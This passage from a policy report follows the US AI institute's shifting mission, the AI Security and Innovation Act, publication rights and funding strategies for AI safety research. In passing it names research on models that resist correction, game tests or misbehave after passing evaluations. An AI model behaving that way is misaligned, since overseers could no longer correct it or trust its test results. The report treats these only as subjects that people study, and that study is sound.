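Courts have restored some cancelled grants, but they can do little when a government department rewrites its own institute's mission. The US institute is especially vulnerable because Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop notes, so officials can change its name, mission and publishing rules without a vote. The universities, companies and charities that work with it have more freedom, since they can refuse its terms or publish on their own.

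### The bill to put the institute into law

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). It would give the institute a basis in law and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

Obernolte had introduced a similar bill two years earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have had the centre keep the United States ahead in research on "the reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems. The word "safety" does not appear in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that members then amended and approved. Its main section is still headed "Artificial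 Intelligence Advancement and Reliability", so the drafters probably started from the 2024 bill and took the word out.

Much of the research agenda survived the change in wording. The centre would measure AI risks and support standards in areas such as robustness and interpretability. Committee members added interpretability research, standards for AI agents, and the study of trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI. A separate bipartisan bill would also have NIST track these trends, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026).

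These amendments name specific subjects to study rather than a field, so a later official could stop using the words "safety" and "security" without removing the duties. This is an argument about drafting, but AI Forge gives it some support because it covers interpretability and control without "safety" in any heading. Subjects the amendments don't name are less secure. For example, one Democrat proposed child safety assessments but withdrew the amendment, so a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers would still have no clear place in the mandate.

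The bill would also make "AI" a legal term with the same meaning as "artificial intelligence", in the section of law that Trump's order later used to define "Super Intelligence". If Congress passed this unchanged, agencies would use a different name from the law's for the same systems, which would be awkward but would not exclude any research.

More depends on the definition of "covered artificial intelligence system", because most of the centre's testing duties apply to such systems. The centre's director would have 180 days to help write the definition, in coordination with the White House science adviser and the heads of national intelligence and cybersecurity. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), did not require that coordination. If the definition covered only systems that help people make weapons or attack networks, research on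 models that resist correction might no longer qualify. A sympathetic director could still include it, since the bill also allows evaluations of "any relevant artificial intelligence system".

The table compares the bill with what has happened to the institute since 2025.

| Event | What the bill provides | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials renamed the institute twice | A name in law | Yes, for the legal name |
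| They left "safety" out of its mission | A broad mandate to measure risks, mainly in terms of security | Partly: safety research is possible but not compulsory |
| The White House removed a director after four days | A duty to appoint a qualified director, with no fixed term | Very little |
| Officials halted reports on models | Permission for the director to publish evaluations | No |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | A home in NIST, and a right to send advice directly to the White House | Very little |
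| Its budget stayed at up to $10 million a year | Authority for $20 million a year | Only if Congress also appropriated the money |

Officials might not call the institute by its legal name. The Department of Defense keeps its name in law, including in this bill, but the administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025.

Transformer argues that a law would help insulate the institute from politics and that greater stability might attract staff. The table suggests that a law would protect the institute's existence better than its independence. Earlier cases also give reason for caution, because a legal mandate doesn't guarantee any researcher's next grant. Congress requires every NSF proposal to discuss broader impacts, yet Cruz's staff flagged most of the grants on their list because of that text. In 2003 NIH's director formally defended the grants under attack, but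 about half of the researchers surveyed still removed words from later proposals.

Clearer wording did little for firearms research at the CDC until Congress also funded it, and the same could happen with the AI centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer reports that a House rule kept the bill from exceeding $20 million.

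A law also has drawbacks. To win votes, its supporters may have to accept wording they dislike. Obernolte's larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the institute, but most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws. H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment, which would make Congress review the institute but would also let opponents end its legal protection without passing a repeal. A precise mandate could become outdated well before then, since AI changes so quickly.

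By mid-November, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the committee vote in June. The 2024 bill also stalled after its committee vote, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). If Congress does not pass the current bill before its session ends in early January, sponsors will have to introduce it again. They could then take wording from Ted Lieu's rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which keeps "safety" in the centre's mandate.

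### The right to publish

A government institute can't sign a contract with itself, so any firm right to publish has to come from Congress. The 16 June draft of H.R. 9363 would have required the director to publish the centre's standards, guidelines and best practices, but the 22 June substitute dropped that duty. Both versions let the director decide whether to publish model evaluations, and neither allows the centre to release a company's information without the company's consent.

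The substitute adds a rule that the centre's publications should go through NIST's normal internal review, as far as the director thinks feasible. That review might stop political appointees from rewriting a finding, but it also gives them another chance to delay it.

Congress could instead require a short public summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, unless the director explained the delay to Congress in writing. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but the public would know how many reports they were holding back, which nobody outside government could tell during the halt of June 2026. A summary could also leave out models' names, as the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 did for American models.

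The main risk is that companies, which take part voluntarily, might stop if they expected embarrassing summaries. The UK institute publishes results for named American models and companies still cooperate with it, which suggests that this risk is manageable.

Outside partners, such as universities, could negotiate a clause that lets them publish after a fixed review period if the agency hasn't responded. Under this clause, the agency could ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as working attack code, but not conclusions or words it dislikes. The clause would matter most in NIST's research agreements, since ordinary grants already leave publication to the researchers.

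A partner that refuses NIST's terms loses access but no federal money, so refusal is easier for a large university than for a small group that needs to test unreleased models. There seems to be no study of whether partners with strong publication clauses keep their research agendas longer, so the case for these clauses rests on argument. The clauses also don't protect a project if the agency cancels it before it has results.

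### More than one funder

The evidence for spreading funding across several sources is better. American stem-cell researchers with private donors or foreign partners recovered best after 2001, and economists' caution seemed to depend on the federal share of their university's research money rather than the amount. A team might therefore be safer with three medium-sized grants from different funders than with one large grant of the same total.

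A team developing tests that models cannot game could fund its small-model experiments with a foundation grant and seek federal money for the testing software. If officials later objected to the word "safety", the team could still finish the experiments. But it would have to write more applications and keep separate accounts, and not every team can find a foundation willing to fund it.

A government institute has fewer options. Companies could pay for part of its work, as they do for the UK institute's alignment fund. But a company that pays for an evaluation of its own model may expect a say in the evaluation, and could later withdraw its money.

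Cooperation between countries may suit institutes better than shared budgets. H.R. 9363 would let the American centre share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries legally classed as foreign adversaries. If institutes in two countries test the same model, one government cannot order both to withhold their results. The UK institute's published results already provide some of this protection. But the arrangement duplicates work and depends on American companies continuing to give a foreign government access to their models. It would also fail if both governments wanted to withhold the same results.

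### Records by content instead of keyword

A public record of research could describe each project by its question, its method, the systems it tests and the outcome it measures. Trained readers would assign the categories, as librarians do for medical papers, and the record would list the old and new names for each category together. A search for "AI safety" would then find a project labelled "mission assurance" if it studied models that behave badly after passing their tests.

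Good evidence, including the study by Xie and colleagues of NIH's minority health count, shows that such records reveal what keywords miss. Nobody has shown that better records keep research funded. They would help Congress and the public notice a loss, but usually after it had happened.

Two other bills that the science committee approved in June would create related records. One would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models, and the other would set up a national database of AI flaws. Both concern AI systems rather than research projects, but their common definitions could help outsiders compare work that researchers describe in different terms.

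The main risk is that hostile officials could use the same records, as congressional staff used NIH's public database in 2003. Vaguer abstracts gave researchers some protection then, but they would not hide a project that trained readers had sorted by content. A university library or charity could run the record and add detailed categories only after a grant ends, but the delay would make the record less useful for spotting current losses. Openness is probably worth the risk for an institute that spends public money, because an agenda that survives only while legislators cannot find it has little democratic support. A researcher with only one grant has more reason to disagree.

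### Calling the research "security"

Researchers can also keep a project going by using the name officials prefer. This worked for Jennifer Bowen's salt-marsh project, and the UK institute's alignment fund has grown under the name "security". But projects that fail to get funded have no award abstract, so nobody knows how often the strategy works.

Obernolte's 2024 bill, with "safety" in its stated purpose, had eight Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. His 2026 bill, which used "security" instead, had two Democrats and five Republicans. The new wording may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support, though much else had changed by then. The 2026 bill has not yet advanced further than the 2024 bill, which the committee approved within two days of its introduction.

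Work that doesn't fit the new word is likely to suffer. When the UK institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, the minister dropped bias from its agenda. NSF's main security programme asks every applicant to identify a specific risk, threat or malicious intent, so the hypothetical team could not simply move there with a project on models that misbehave without an attacker. Adding an attacker to satisfy reviewers would change the topic of the research. Many of the projects that got new descriptions in NIH's 2025 screening also got new aims, though a team may keep more of its original plan if it chooses its own wording and no agency is withholding its money.

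"Security" can also make secrecy seem more natural. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the US institute from the Commerce Department to Energy, War or State. Those departments have useful expertise, and Commerce's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety, but a military department would probably publish less. Secrecy isn't inevitable under the new word, since the UK's AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal.

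Relabelling is easiest to defend when the new name is accurate and the research question stays the same. Researchers should also keep the old term somewhere public. Outside partners can do this easily. The invented team could write "reliable measurement" in its federal proposal and "AI safety" in its papers, because the order on "Super Intelligence" does not bind universities. The US institute must use the official term in new reports, but it could publish a list of its projects' former names.

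Those precautions help outsiders find the research that continues, but they don't help researchers whose subject has no acceptable synonym. If alignment researchers can honestly describe their work as security research but fairness researchers cannot, alignment researchers may have less reason to object when a government drops fairness. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens.
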